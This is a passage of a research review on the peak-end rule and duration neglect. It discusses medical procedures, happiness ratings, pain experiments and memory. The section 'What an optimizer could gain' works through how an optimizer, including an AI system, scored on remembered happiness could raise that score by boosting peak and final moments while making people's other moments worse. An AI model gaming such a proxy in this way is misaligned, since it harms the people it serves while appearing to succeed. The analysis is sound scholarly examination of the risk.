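Before any results from the trial were out, Broome asked whether a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure should stop at once or let the pain tail off. Letting it tail off causes more pain but leaves the patient with a better opinion of the whole procedure. Broome reports that Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend doing this, and Broome agrees with him.

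Broome explains this by contrasting pain with pleasure. He sees no reason to make a concert-goer stay for pleasant but duller music if she would rather leave after the best piece, because enjoyment is valuable to the person who has it and she can judge its value for herself. But he thinks pain is bad in itself, so a patient's later opinion can't make more of it acceptable. He concedes that philosophers have had trouble turning this contrast into a consistent theory.

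Beardman rejects the explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She argues that people might prefer the better ending for several reasons, and that the right response depends on which reason applies. Perrett (1999), by contrast, argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that the experiments pose no serious dilemma for doctors. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion from research on pain.

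In Broome's example, the patient gains only a better memory. That may be worth something, since an unpleasant memory is itself unpleasant. The colonoscopy trial also aimed to make people more willing to return for a test that can find cancer early. Colorectal cancer was killing about 60,000 Americans a year when the paper on the trial was written, and a minute or so of mild discomfort is very minor by comparison.

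Besides the extra minute, a patient who comes back because of a better memory has another colonoscopy, with nearly half an hour of pain at an average level between 3 and 4. This is well worth it for someone who needs the test, but Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a repeat is not always necessary, and a patient who doesn't need one goes through a second unpleasant procedure for nothing. A doctor who uses the technique therefore needs good reason to think the patient ought to return.

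Consent is a harder problem, because the trial's patients had agreed in writing to take part in research and patients in ordinary care would not have. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Richard Armitage accepts that doctors needn't explain every detail of what they do, but argues that they should explain whatever a patient would consider significant. He argues that most patients would consider extra pain with no immediate medical benefit significant. He also argues that the practice isn't a "nudge", a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose, since patients can't refuse extra minutes they don't know about.

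Armitage considers a defence from the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harmful side effect of a good act under certain conditions. One condition is that the harm must not be the means to the good. Here the harm is the means, because the mild discomfort at the end improves the memory. Another condition is that the good can't be achieved without the harm, but there are other ways to get people to attend screening. Doctors could also reduce pain at its worst point, which may improve the memory more, since Armitage cites a meta-analysis in which peaks mattered more than endings.

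The obvious answer is to tell patients, but Armitage worries that this might destroy the effect, much as a placebo may work less well on a person who knows what it is. He calls for research on the question. The cold-water experiment gives some reason for optimism, because some of the men chose the longer trial knowing that it was longer. They did not know why the experimenter had added the extra time, though, which might make a difference. A hospital could also explain the technique in general terms well before the procedure and let each patient decide.

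Redelmeier and colleagues end by advising doctors to use "special gentleness and care at the end" of an unpleasant procedure when the patient is awake, a more modest suggestion than one might expect from their experiment. Gentle removal adds no pain and needs no secrecy, so it avoids nearly all of these objections.

### Later trials, and sedation

Since then, researchers have tried the idea in other procedures. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique* (2021) covered 82 people having their first cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a thin camera. For 37 of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for two minutes without moving it. Their mean pain score was 11.97, against 23.20 for the others, and they reported less anxiety. The researchers describe this as a decrease in pain and recommend the method as a free way to improve comfort. However, patients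 filled in the questionnaire after the procedure, so they were rating it from memory. Their experience during the examination could have been the same or slightly worse.

The strongest follow-up comes from cervical screening. In *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 266 women in Taiwan to a standard test or one in which the person doing the test held the speculum still for another 15 seconds before removing it (NY Headache, *How to reduce pain recollection*, 2023). The women were behind a privacy curtain and did not know about the extra step. Five minutes later, those who had the longer test recalled pain of 2.12 out of 10, compared with 3.12 in the standard group. They still recalled less pain a year later, and were more willing to have the test again.

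If those 15 seconds are painless, Broome's objection no longer applies, because the women gain a better memory without any extra pain. The objection about consent remains, since some women would surely want to know why the speculum was still there.

The colonoscopy patients showed that willingness to return does not guarantee returning. National Taiwan University Hospital is leading a five-site trial, still recruiting in March 2026, to see whether the modified test raises attendance. With 248 women, it is considerably smaller than the colonoscopy trial, which could not establish a five-point difference.

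About nine in ten patients in the 2003 trial had received a sedative or painkiller, most often midazolam, which can impair memory of events after the dose. The extended ending had the same effect on remembered discomfort after the researchers adjusted for these drugs. However, most of the doses were small, and the findings apply to people who were awake.

Sedation also reduces pain, which leaves less for a gentler ending to soften. *Efficacy and safety analysis of midazolam combined with dezocine sedation and analgesia* compared sedated and unsedated colonoscopy in patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Overall pain averaged 0.79 with midazolam and the painkiller dezocine, and 2.98 without sedation. About 94% of the sedated patients said they would choose the same method again, against 78% of the unsedated ones. Everyone knew who had been sedated, and patients who say they would repeat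 a procedure may not return for it, but the gap is much wider than any produced by extending the ending. About a quarter of the sedated patients had partial amnesia, so their low ratings may partly reflect forgotten pain.

Many people who have bowel screening now report little pain. In the *WASh multicentre randomised controlled trial*, which compared two techniques for examining the lower bowel in English screening, 84% of patients reported no pain or only mild pain immediately afterwards. Among those who answered a survey the next day, the figure was 74%.

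## How much peaks and endings matter once the average is known

In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, patients' average pain predicted their memories better than their worst or final pain did. An average gives every moment the same weight, so this result is a problem for the peak-end rule. To test the rule properly, a researcher has to work out how well the peak and ending would predict judgements based only on the average, then check whether they predict people's actual judgements any better.

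### Why a high correlation proves little

Imagine a man who rates ten moments of every evening and then judges each evening by its exact average. Good evenings tend to be good throughout, so suppose that any two moments of the same evening correlate at 0.3. The man gives the last moment no special weight, but it will still correlate with his overall judgements. If every moment varies by the same amount from one evening to the next, the correlation between any single moment and the average of $n$ moments is

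$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two moments. With ten moments and $\rho = 0.3$, this is $\sqrt{0.37}$, or about 0.61.

A researcher who looked only at endings would therefore report a large end effect in this man, although he has none. The third moment and the seventh would have the same correlation of 0.61. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation falls only to $\sqrt{0.3}$, about 0.55, as $n$ grows. The formula doesn't cover the peak, which has no fixed position, but evenings with a higher average usually have a higher peak too.

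The usual remedy is to put the average, the peak and the ending into the same regression, which finds the combination of weights that best predicts the judgement. If the peak and the ending still get sizeable weights, they help predict the judgement even when the average is known. Experiments that change the ending, like the colonoscopy trial, usually change the average too.

Even when changing an ending clearly has an effect, the reason may still be unclear. Psychologists have reproduced findings that look like an end effect and found evidence that other processes caused them. In their experiments, an episode did not count for more simply because it came last. If a mild ending helps mainly because it brings relief, a pleasant last five minutes may do little for a party that was pleasant all along.

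### The meta-analysis

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The pooled correlation of peaks and endings with retrospective ratings was 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variance in ratings. An earlier version of the work, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), reported almost the same correlation, 0.57, from 85 studies that reported a peak effect and 95 that reported an end effect. That correlation was similar across most of the groups of people, kinds of experience and research methods that Alaybek compared.

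The 2022 paper describes this as strong support for the peak-end rule. But the correlation for the overall average was about as strong, and 0.58 is slightly lower than the figure for the man who averages his evenings. Peaks and endings clearly predict retrospective ratings well, but a correlation of this size could arise without anyone giving them extra weight.

The comparison with beginnings is more useful. Someone who averages gives the first moment as much weight as the last, yet the first moment predicted overall ratings less well than the peak and the ending did. This supports the peak-end rule, although there may be another explanation. If nearly everyone starts an experience feeling much the same, the first rating varies too little to predict anything. Alaybek and colleagues also found that duration had essentially no effect. That supports duration neglect but doesn't help decide between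 the two rules, because averaging ignores duration too.

Some research in this area has turned out to be unreliable. A 2017 corrigendum in the *Journal of Product & Brand Management* reports errors in the data of "Peak-end pizza", a 2015 article by David Just, Ozge Sigirci and Brian Wansink. Alaybek and colleagues evidently knew of such problems in behavioural research. They cite news reports about retracted papers by Wansink and about an expression of concern over another scientist's work, as well as a 2021 analysis that found evidence of fraud in a field experiment on dishonesty.

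A few fabricated studies could not have produced the pooled figure. If ten of the 174 effect sizes were invented correlations of 0.9, removing them would lower the unweighted mean only from 0.58 to 0.56. The overlap between peak-end scores and the average of the experience is a more serious problem, because it affects honest studies as much as dishonest ones.

### Four weeks of ordinary life

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, examined the overlap directly. They analysed 131,575 momentary ratings from 1,889 people, an average of about 70 each, in four German and Polish samples. Most participants were women and many were students. For four weeks, they received four or five prompts a day to rate from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that they felt happy. In two of the samples, the question was about their latest activity or social contact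 in the past hour.

At the end, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy" from 1 to 5. Nearly 800 people also answered one of two further questions, assigned at random. One group rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, and the other estimated their average response to the prompts.

The researchers took each person's happiest single rating as the peak and the last rating as the end. For the general question, the ending correlated 0.51 with people's answers. But the average correlated 0.68 with those answers and 0.63 with the ending, so if people had relied on the average alone, the ending would still have had a correlation of

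$$0.68 \times 0.63 \approx 0.43$$

The same calculation for the peak gives 0.39, against an actual 0.48. Most of each correlation is therefore a by-product of the average, but something is left over. The regressions show how much:

| Question | Weight of average | Weight of peak | Weight of end | Variance explained by average alone | With peak and end added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 0.515 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
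| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.470 | 0.016 | 0.101 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average response to the prompts | 0.673 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

These weights are in standard deviations. Suppose two people had the same average and peak, but one gave a last rating one standard deviation higher (1.24 points on the six-point scale). With a weight of 0.136, that person's answer to the general question would be about an eighth of a point higher on its five-point scale. A difference of one standard deviation in the average (only 0.77 points) went with a difference of nearly half a point in that answer.

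Adding the peak and the ending raised the explained variance by just 2.4 percentage points, which makes them look trivial. But the ending is one rating out of about 70. Converting the weights into points on the rating scales shows how much the answer rises when a single rating is one point higher:

$$\text{ordinary moment: } \frac{0.515 \times 0.90/0.77}{70} \approx 0.009$$

$$\text{last moment: } 0.009 + 0.136 \times \frac{0.90}{1.24} \approx 0.11$$

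Here 0.90 is the standard deviation of the answers. The last moment counted about twelve times as much as an ordinary one, but the ordinary moments together counted several times as much as the last. Both are consistent with the small rise in explained variance.

Twelve times may be too high or too low as an estimate of the weight people give to the ending. People answered the final questionnaire soon after the last prompts, so a passing mood could have affected both and inflated the estimate. But a single answer on a six-point scale is a crude measurement, which tends to shrink the estimated weight. The peak's weight is also hard to estimate because the average person's happiest rating was 5.49 out of 6, so most people reached the top of the scale at least once and their peaks hardly differed. However, the researchers also tried defining the peak as the most extreme rating in either direction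 and, as planned in advance, concentrated on the definition that predicted better, which slightly favours the peak.

People may also have good reason to let peaks and endings count. Scharbert and colleagues point out that someone judging their life in general may learn more from rare, intense experiences than from many ordinary ones, and that recent experiences show where their life is heading. The general question wasn't about the four weeks, so giving extra weight to the last few days isn't necessarily a mistake.

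### Asking for the average

When people estimated their average response, the weights of the peak (0.013) and the ending (0.044) were no longer distinguishable from zero. For the question about the past four weeks, only the ending had a statistically significant weight, but adding both the peak and the ending did not significantly improve the prediction.

Two psychological theories had suggested opposite results. The first holds that people answer a familiar general question quickly, from a few salient memories, but think harder about a more demanding question and rely less on those memories. The second holds that a specific question makes people recall particular memories, so any distortions in those memories should matter more. The results for single moments fit the first theory better, but thinking harder doesn't seem to be enough to bring answers closer to people's average ratings. The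 question about the past four weeks matched those averages less well than the general question did.

Scharbert and colleagues suspect that trying to recall a whole month overwhelms people, who then fall back on how they feel when asked. Asking about the prompts may work better because it gives people a definite set of moments to think about, so it might guard against this. The comparison with the general question is imperfect, because all 1,889 people answered that question, including a sample of more than a thousand Germans who were not asked either of the other questions.

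Even when people were asked to estimate their average response, the happiest day and happiest week still had statistically significant weights, of 0.152 and 0.208. This might be because people sensibly treat a very good week as better evidence of a good month than a very good minute. But the happiest week also contains about a quarter of the ratings in the average and correlates with it at 0.89, so the two are hard to separate. Across all three questions and all three lengths of time, 10 of the 18 peak and end effects were statistically significant.

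A retrospective rating can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with peaks or endings. People remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had reported in their momentary ratings. For anxiety, the gap was 1.20 standard deviations among those asked about the past four weeks and 0.67 among those who estimated their average response. For stress, the figures were 1.13 and 0.46. The gap for happiness was about a third of a standard deviation with either wording.

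### Good weeks and bad weeks

Scharbert and colleagues found that the effects of the peak and the ending depended on the feeling. Peaks mattered more than endings for anxiety, and the ending had no effect for stress. A large American survey suggests that the difference between good and bad feelings is systematic.

In the National Study of Daily Experiences, interviewers telephoned adults on seven consecutive evenings and asked how much of the time they had felt various good and bad emotions since the last call. On the final evening, they also asked how often people had felt each emotion during the week. Among 1,812 participants, the seven-day average was the best predictor of the weekly answer, with a weight of 0.707 for good feelings and 0.628 for bad ones. For good feelings, the last day had an additional weight of 0.220 and the best day had practically none (0.004). For bad feelings, the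 worst day had an additional weight of 0.213 and the last day had practically none (−0.007).

A likely reason is that people remember bad experiences better than good ones. They still remember a terrible Tuesday at the end of the week, while pleasant days blur together and the most recent is easiest to recall. The last day's report and the weekly report came from the same telephone call, but a cheerful mood that evening probably doesn't explain the result, because mood should have produced an end effect for bad feelings too, and there was none.

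A smaller, five-day test included 162 people in its main analysis, many of them students. The pattern was the same, but the differences between good and bad feelings could easily have been due to chance. Participants also rated their feelings several times a day. When the researchers used these momentary ratings instead of daily summaries, the worst moment of the week still affected how bad people said the week had been, with a weight of 0.371. The last moment had no clear effect on either kind of feeling.

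So in ordinary weeks, a formula that weights peak and end equally doesn't describe memories of good or bad feelings well. People's memories of bad feelings lean towards the worst part, while their memories of good feelings lean towards the most recent part, at least when each part is a whole day.

### Two gifts or one

Small gifts are a simple way to test the rule on good experiences, because adding a less exciting second gift makes the ending worse without taking anything away. Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) reported that trick-or-treating children who got a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than those who got only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, thought the original samples were too small and ran three experiments with a total of 988 people aged 2 to 97.

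In the first experiment, 560 people received a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both, and rated how they felt about what they had been given on a seven-point scale of smiling faces. The Mars bar alone scored 5.72 and the lollipop alone scored 4.53. If people had averaged the peak and the end, a Mars bar followed by a lollipop should have scored

$$\frac{5.72 + 4.53}{2} \approx 5.1$$

It actually scored 5.76. A statistical comparison favoured no peak-end effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. With only two gifts, the plain average is also 5.1, so this result counts equally against averaging and the peak-end rule. It doesn't support adding up the gifts' scores either, because the extra lollipop hardly raised satisfaction.

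A second experiment with 203 students gave a similar result, though the evidence was weaker, at about 3 to 1. In the third, which used toys, children aged 8 to 15 rated a set of magnetic rocks 6.04 and the rocks followed by a wooden craft stick 5.50. The peak-end rule predicts a drop, but this one could have been chance. Children who got the stick first and the rocks last gave a rating of 5.46, even though the rocks were then both the peak and the end. Younger children didn't rate one toy above the other, so their answers couldn't test the rule. Across all three experiments, Mah and Bernstein put the evidence at nearly 8 to 1 against a peak-end effect.

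Receiving a gift takes a few seconds, and people rated the gifts straight away, so they had little to remember and no long series of feelings to combine. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people can judge such simple events accurately without a shortcut. That seems right, so their results have little bearing on how people judge a hospital visit or a month of ordinary life.

### Train journeys and street sounds

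Two papers from 2026 study experiences that last long enough to change, and they reach different conclusions about averages. In *Which Moments Matter?*, Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026) studied 2,576 public transport trips by 349 people in Hamburg, Berlin and Tuttlingen. An app asked travellers to rate the journey on several scales from 1 to 5 every five minutes, and asked very similar questions on arrival. The researchers compared how well different summaries of the trip predicted the final rating, using the Akaike information criterion, on which a lower number means a better fit.

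| Summary of the trip | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Worst moment and ending | 3,330 |
| Ending only | 3,509 |
| Average of all moments | 3,768 |
| Worst moment only | 3,858 |
| Most extreme moment, good or bad, and ending | 3,920 |
| Duration | 5,844 |

The worst moment combined with the ending predicted final ratings best, explaining 65% of the variance. The standard peak-end rule, which counts the most extreme moment whether it is good or bad, predicted them less well than the plain average. An unusually good moment on a train apparently does little to offset the bad ones. This fits the finding that the worst parts of an experience dominate memories of bad feelings.

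However, the table exaggerates the importance of the ending. One of the eight questions in the full version of the final questionnaire asked how satisfied travellers were with the situation at the end of the journey, so the overall rating included a rating of the ending. One of the questions during the trip also asked people to compare the trip "so far" with an ideal one, so a traveller's last momentary rating was partly a judgement of the whole journey.

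Bosch and colleagues worried that travellers might repeat the answers they had given a few minutes earlier, so they replaced the last rating with the one before it. The worst moment and this earlier rating still predicted better than the average, with a score of 3,449. That makes repetition less likely, but the earlier rating also included a judgement of the trip so far. Each calculation used only one summary at a time, so none shows how much weight the worst moment and the ending would keep once the average was known.

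Bosch and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Abenoza, Cats and Susilo, in which an average weighted by duration performed better than the peak-end rule for journeys with several legs. The travellers rated each leg only after the journey, which may have encouraged them to add the legs up.

Averages did better in *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Across 1,782 trials, 33 people listened to 30-second recordings of 18 London streets while watching a picture or video of each. They moved a cursor throughout to show how pleasant and how eventful the street seemed, then rated it on eight adjectives such as "calm" and "chaotic". The average over the full 30 seconds matched these later ratings best, with an error of 0.902, compared with 0.932 for the last ten seconds, 0.940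 for the middle ten and 1.032 for the first ten.

The last ten seconds were only a slightly better predictor than the middle ten, which is little evidence of a special role for endings. But endings had little chance to matter in these recordings, because ratings changed most in the opening seconds and then settled, so the last ten seconds usually resembled what came before. A 30-second average is also less noisy than a ten-second one because it contains three times as much data.

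Hou and colleagues describe earlier research that helps explain when endings matter. In three-minute simulated walks through a city, people's overall ratings depended mainly on average pleasantness. Recent moments and the trend over time further helped predict the ratings for sequences that researchers had arranged, but not for natural ones. Researchers can make an experience improve steadily or end on a sharp change, but many ordinary experiences do neither, so their endings are much like the rest.

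### What an optimizer could gain

Suppose an optimizer, meaning any person, firm or AI system that selects actions because they raise a given score, is scored on people's answer to "In general, I feel happy". Suppose also that the weights in Scharbert and colleagues' data describe what would happen if someone changed particular moments. Raising all 70 of a person's momentary ratings by one point would then raise the answer by about 0.88 points. Raising only the happiest moment and the last one by one point would raise it by about 0.30 points, roughly a third as much.

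This probably overstates what an optimizer could achieve. The weights come from differences between people, and a cheerful person may have happier peaks and also report being happier, without the peaks causing the report. Most people's best moments were also near the top of the scale, which left little room to improve them. For bad experiences, the worst moment is the more promising target, and making it less bad also improves the experience itself.

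The same weights show how an optimizer could raise the score while making people less happy. If it made the two favoured moments one point better and the other 68 half a point worse, the answer to the general question would barely change, but the sum of the momentary ratings would fall by 32 points, or about 12%. If the other 68 moments worsened by any less than half a point, the answer would rise slightly. If the score were instead people's estimate of their average response, the half-point trade would lower it by about a third of a point, so the optimizer would have a reason not to make it.

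## Why length drops out of the judgement, and when it counts

Duration neglect has held up better than the peak-end rule. In the 2022 meta-analysis, length had practically no effect on retrospective ratings. Yet almost everyone would say that two hours of toothache are worse than one. People may not register how long an experience lasts, or they may know but not use the information when they judge. They may also be unable to tell whether 25 minutes is long or short for that kind of experience, because they have nothing to compare it with.

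### Do people notice the length?

People can be very bad at tracking time. In *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration* (2015), participants saw pictures or names for a total of 16, 24 or 32 seconds and then estimated how long each had been shown. Their estimates rose with the true length for pictures, but not for names. Overall, doubling the time from 16 to 32 seconds raised the average estimate by less than three seconds, from 21.9 to 24.6.

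Some duration neglect may therefore occur because people don't know how long an episode lasted, but people also neglect lengths they know. About half of the men in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had been longer, and whether they knew had little to do with which one they chose. In the 1992 study of discomfort ratings, participants could see the length of each episode on the page and still gave it almost no weight.

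### Knowing the length without using it

In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), Kahneman and two of his critics, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, set out where they agreed and disagreed. All three accept that people normally remember an episode in a form that leaves out its length. Kahneman proposes that people store a typical moment with its feeling attached, and store the length separately as a bare fact. In his account, the feeling then decides what they prefer, unless something directs their attention to the length.

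Kahneman sees duration neglect as one case of a more general habit of neglecting quantity. People asked how much it is worth to prevent an ecological disaster tend to picture one suffering animal and pay little attention to how many there are. They also pay too little attention to sample size when they draw conclusions from data. Ariely and Loewenstein find the comparison intriguing but want more evidence that a single mechanism is responsible.

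They do agree that length isn't the only thing people neglect. They predict that people who looked at a series of unpleasant pictures, each with a stated payment, and later chose between pictures from memory would show "money neglect", because they would remember the pictures more vividly than the sums.

If attention is the problem, length should start to count once people notice that it varies. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000), in *Determinants of the remembered utility of aversive sounds*, played each participant unpleasant sounds that varied in length and loudness. Longer sounds did get worse ratings, but the extra length made a rating worse by roughly the same amount whether the sound was loud or quiet. If participants had been adding up their annoyance, extra length would have mattered more for loud sounds, since ten more seconds at an annoyance of 8 add 80, while ten more at 2 add only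 20. Participants seem to have judged how annoying a typical moment was and then made a separate, modest correction for length.

### Heat that changes and heat that doesn't

What happens during an experience can also make its length noticeable. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), Ariely applied a computer-controlled heating element to the forearms of 20 volunteers. Each volunteer went through 64 short trials and rated the pain of each trial from 0 to 100 as soon as it ended.

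Some trials kept the heat constant, at a temperature between 45 and 48 °C, for either 10 or 14 seconds. In others the temperature changed. One pattern, for example, stayed at 45 °C for the first half and then climbed to 48 °C, and another was its mirror image. Ariely ran each changing pattern in three versions. The first lasted 10 seconds, the second stretched the same pattern to 14 seconds, and the third reached 14 seconds by holding the first and last temperatures for two extra seconds each. He needed the third version to tell whether people were responding to the longer time or to the slower change.

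With constant heat, the extra four seconds had no reliable overall effect on the ratings. With changing heat, timing did have a reliable effect. Ariely had predicted this difference from research on adaptation, which shows that people become less sensitive to a stimulus that stays the same. (An image held perfectly still on the retina fades until the viewer can't see it.)

Even then, length mattered much less than the order of the temperatures. Ariely converted the ratings to a scale with a standard deviation of 10. A pattern that ended hot scored about 10 points higher than its mirror image, although both delivered the same total heat. The published statistics imply a gap of only about 3 points between the best- and worst-rated timings. In a second experiment, which used mechanical pressure instead of heat, people also judged mainly by the final intensity and the trend over the second half.

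Ariely had been a burn patient for a long time, and nurses had removed his dressings with fast, strong pulls. Of the 18 staff he surveyed at a burn centre, 89% believed that patients would remember less pain after a shorter, more intense removal. His results suggest they were wrong, but four seconds is a small difference in length, and changing dressings can take much longer than 14 seconds.

### Long compared with what?

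Most people who have a colonoscopy don't know how long one usually takes, so they may remember that theirs lasted 25 minutes without knowing whether that is long or short. Morewedge, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity*, argue that this is why people ignore the length of an event they judge on its own. Length should affect their judgement of a familiar kind of event, because they can compare it with how long such events usually last.

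In experiments with both hypothetical and real experiences, participants took length into account when the experience was familiar, but not when it was unfamiliar. In the most convincing experiment, participants heard an unfamiliar noise. Its length affected the judgements of people who were told it was a telephone ringing, but not of those who heard it without a label. Everyone had the same sensations to remember, so the label must have changed how they judged the length.

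A lack of comparisons can't fully explain duration neglect, though. The doctors in the 1996 colonoscopy study also neglected length, although they presumably knew how long the procedure usually took. The students in the 1992 study judged two dozen episodes, so they had plenty to compare, but length still hardly affected their ratings.

That second result also fits poorly with Kahneman's account. He expects people to neglect duration completely only when each person sees a single length, and expects duration to have some effect whenever the same person sees several. Duration did have an effect in 1992, but it was tiny for people who had the lengths in front of them.

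### Replacing the numbers with a graph

Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the 1992 result came from how the episodes were displayed. People find it natural to estimate the average when they see a column of numbers like 2, 5, 8. A bar chart of the same ratings makes it easy to see the bars' total area, which is close to adding the ratings up.

In their first experiment, 113 students in California rated other people's uncomfortable experiences from 0 to 100, with instructions almost identical to those of 1992. One group saw lists of numbers. A second saw bar charts that always had room for ten bars, or 50 minutes, so a 15-minute episode left seven spaces empty. A third saw lists of numbers with ten slots, to check whether the empty spaces alone drew attention to length.

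The main comparison used episodes of 15, 25 and 35 minutes with the same average discomfort. When the episodes were presented as lists, the mean rating across both kinds of list rose only from 45 for the shortest episodes to 48 for the longest. The rise was roughly 12 points with charts, judging by the published averages, and the differences between all three lengths were statistically significant.

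Liersch and McKenzie say that the charts eliminated duration neglect. That is a little strong. The average discomfort in these episodes was 5, so someone who simply added the numbers would have gone from

$$3 \times 5 = 15 \quad \text{to} \quad 7 \times 5 = 35,$$

a rise of 20 points. The people who saw charts gave length a good deal of weight, but not as much as adding would require.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, Liersch and McKenzie cut each chart off where the episode ended. Some of these charts were wider for longer episodes, which made length, if anything, more obvious. But the bars filled about the same share of the chart however long the episode was, and the effect of length shrank. With the cut-off charts, ratings rose from 45 to 50, with nearly all of the rise between 15 and 25 minutes. So drawing attention to length isn't enough unless people also have an easy way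 to combine it with intensity.

The same data help with an older question, whether people judge by two moments or by all of them. Liersch and McKenzie worked out which rule best described each student:

| What the student saw | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with ten slots | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Chart with room for ten bars | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

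Among students who saw the original kind of list, three times as many averaged the list as used its peak and end. This difference didn't show in the group's mean ratings, which correlated 0.87 with the average and 0.84 with the peak-end score. When Liersch and McKenzie removed the 19% who used the peak and end, the correlation with the average rose to 0.95 and the correlation with the peak-end score fell to 0.63. A minority had made the whole group appear to follow the peak-end rule. The 94% figure from the 1992 study also came from group means, which is a good reason to distrust it.

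But the second row of the table is a reason for caution about the first. Adding some empty slots to a list of numbers apparently changed the majority strategy from averaging to using the peak and the end. Liersch and McKenzie think this is probably random variation, and if so, the sorting of individual students is not very precise.

None of these students had to remember anything. Charts might help patients choose between two treatments if somebody had recorded how each treatment felt, but a person looking back on their own treatment has no chart.

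### Maybe length is the wrong thing to ask about

People who ignore length may also simply be answering a question about intensity, as the 1992 participants may have done. Kahneman, Ariely and Loewenstein accept that when people are asked how painful a colonoscopy was, they normally describe the worst part. They also agree that it is hard to word an instruction to rate "total pain" so that participants understand it as intended.

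Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, therefore changed the question. They ran four studies in which participants went through unpleasant sequences that differed in length and in how they started, changed and ended. In one study, participants said how much money they would want to accept the pain. Naming a price gives people an obvious reason to think about quantity, and length had a robust effect on the prices, even though participants priced the sequences one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that ordinary conversational habits cause at least some of the duration neglect found in ratings.

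Kahneman objects that each participant had experienced sequences of different lengths, which is known to draw attention to length whatever question is asked. He also points out that duration neglect appeared when students ranked film clips for a videotape instead of rating them. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the students may have expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would run. Kahneman calls this a strained reading of the instructions. He is probably right, because the students read that the tape would consist of clips they had just seen.

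Kahneman's other example is weaker. About a month after their colonoscopies, 89 of the patients in the 1996 study said whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray if they had to have one in future. Their answers had a correlation of 0.01 with the length of the procedure, a result the researchers had left out of the original paper by mistake. But the peak and the end also explained less than 4% of the variation in the answers, so patients weren't choosing mainly on the basis of their own pain record. Most had also taken drugs that can distort the sense of time. Kahneman replies that their worst pain still averaged 7.7 out of 10 and that someone had asked them for a rating every minute.

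Ariely and Loewenstein make a better argument about these patients. They asked four experts, who thought the length of one colonoscopy doesn't predict the length of the same person's next one. If that is true, a patient deciding whether to have another *should* ignore how long the last one took.

They argue more generally that remembering intensity and length separately is sensible. A shopper who remembers the price per kilo can work out the cost of any amount, whereas one who remembers only last week's bill has to work out the price per kilo first. Similarly, someone who remembers how unpleasant a train is per hour can judge a journey of any length. On this view, leaving length out of the memory causes bad choices only if people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't stop it when they want to, and could have predicted its length from the last one.

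Ariely and Loewenstein think this combination is rare, because people choose a route home or a time to go to the supermarket with a good idea of how long each option will take. Kahneman thinks people usually judge experiences one at a time and later go back to whatever left a good memory, without thinking about length. All three doubt that more experiments could easily settle which kind of decision is more common. The results for familiar and unfamiliar experiences suggest that each side is right about some decisions. Commuters know what counts as a long commute, but a patient having an unfamiliar procedure may not know how long it normally takes.

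### Labour and prison

Four extra seconds of heat may be too little for anyone to care about. Childbirth is a much better test, because labour can take a few hours or more than a day, and mothers have good reason to remember how long it lasted. In the joint comment, Ariely and colleagues named labour pain as a case in which length might be the most important thing people remember.

Ariely later helped to test this in *In Pain Thou Shalt Bring Forth Children* (Chajut, Caspi and colleagues, 2014), which compared women's pain ratings during labour with what they remembered two days and two months after giving birth. Their memories were close to the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end, and the length of the labour had relatively little effect. The women had presumably noticed how long labour took, but the researchers asked them to recall how *intense* the pain had been, so leaving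 out the length was a reasonable way to answer. The study shows that the remembered intensity of even a very long ordeal can depend very little on its length. It leaves open whether mothers think a 20-hour labour is worse than a 5-hour one.

Prison terms differ in length even more, and judges give longer ones partly on the assumption that a longer stay will leave a worse memory and a stronger reason not to come back. Raaijmakers, de Keijser and colleagues (2017) tested the first part of this assumption with 696 people who had left Dutch prisons about six months earlier. The severity they had felt in prison strongly predicted the severity they remembered, whatever the length of their stay. If length had any effect, it was that longer stays were remembered as less severe.

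Fredrickson and Kahneman had raised this possibility in 1993. Adaptation is a plausible explanation, and in a doctoral thesis, Raaijmakers (2017) found that the severity prisoners experienced changed substantially during their imprisonment. But courts do not assign prison terms at random, so people with long sentences may differ from those with short ones in age or previous experience of prison, and may live under different conditions in prison.

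The assumption about deterrence has a second weakness. According to the thesis, how severe people had found prison was unrelated to whether they reoffended after release. A longer sentence might still prevent crime by keeping someone locked up, or by frightening people who have never been to prison, since the length of a sentence is very clear when it is announced in advance.

### Whole lives

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked participants to judge the life of Jen, a fictional woman who died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. In one version she had been extremely happy all her life. In another she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones. The researchers also varied whether she lived about 30 years or about 60. Participants rated how desirable her life had been as a whole and how much total happiness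 she had experienced.

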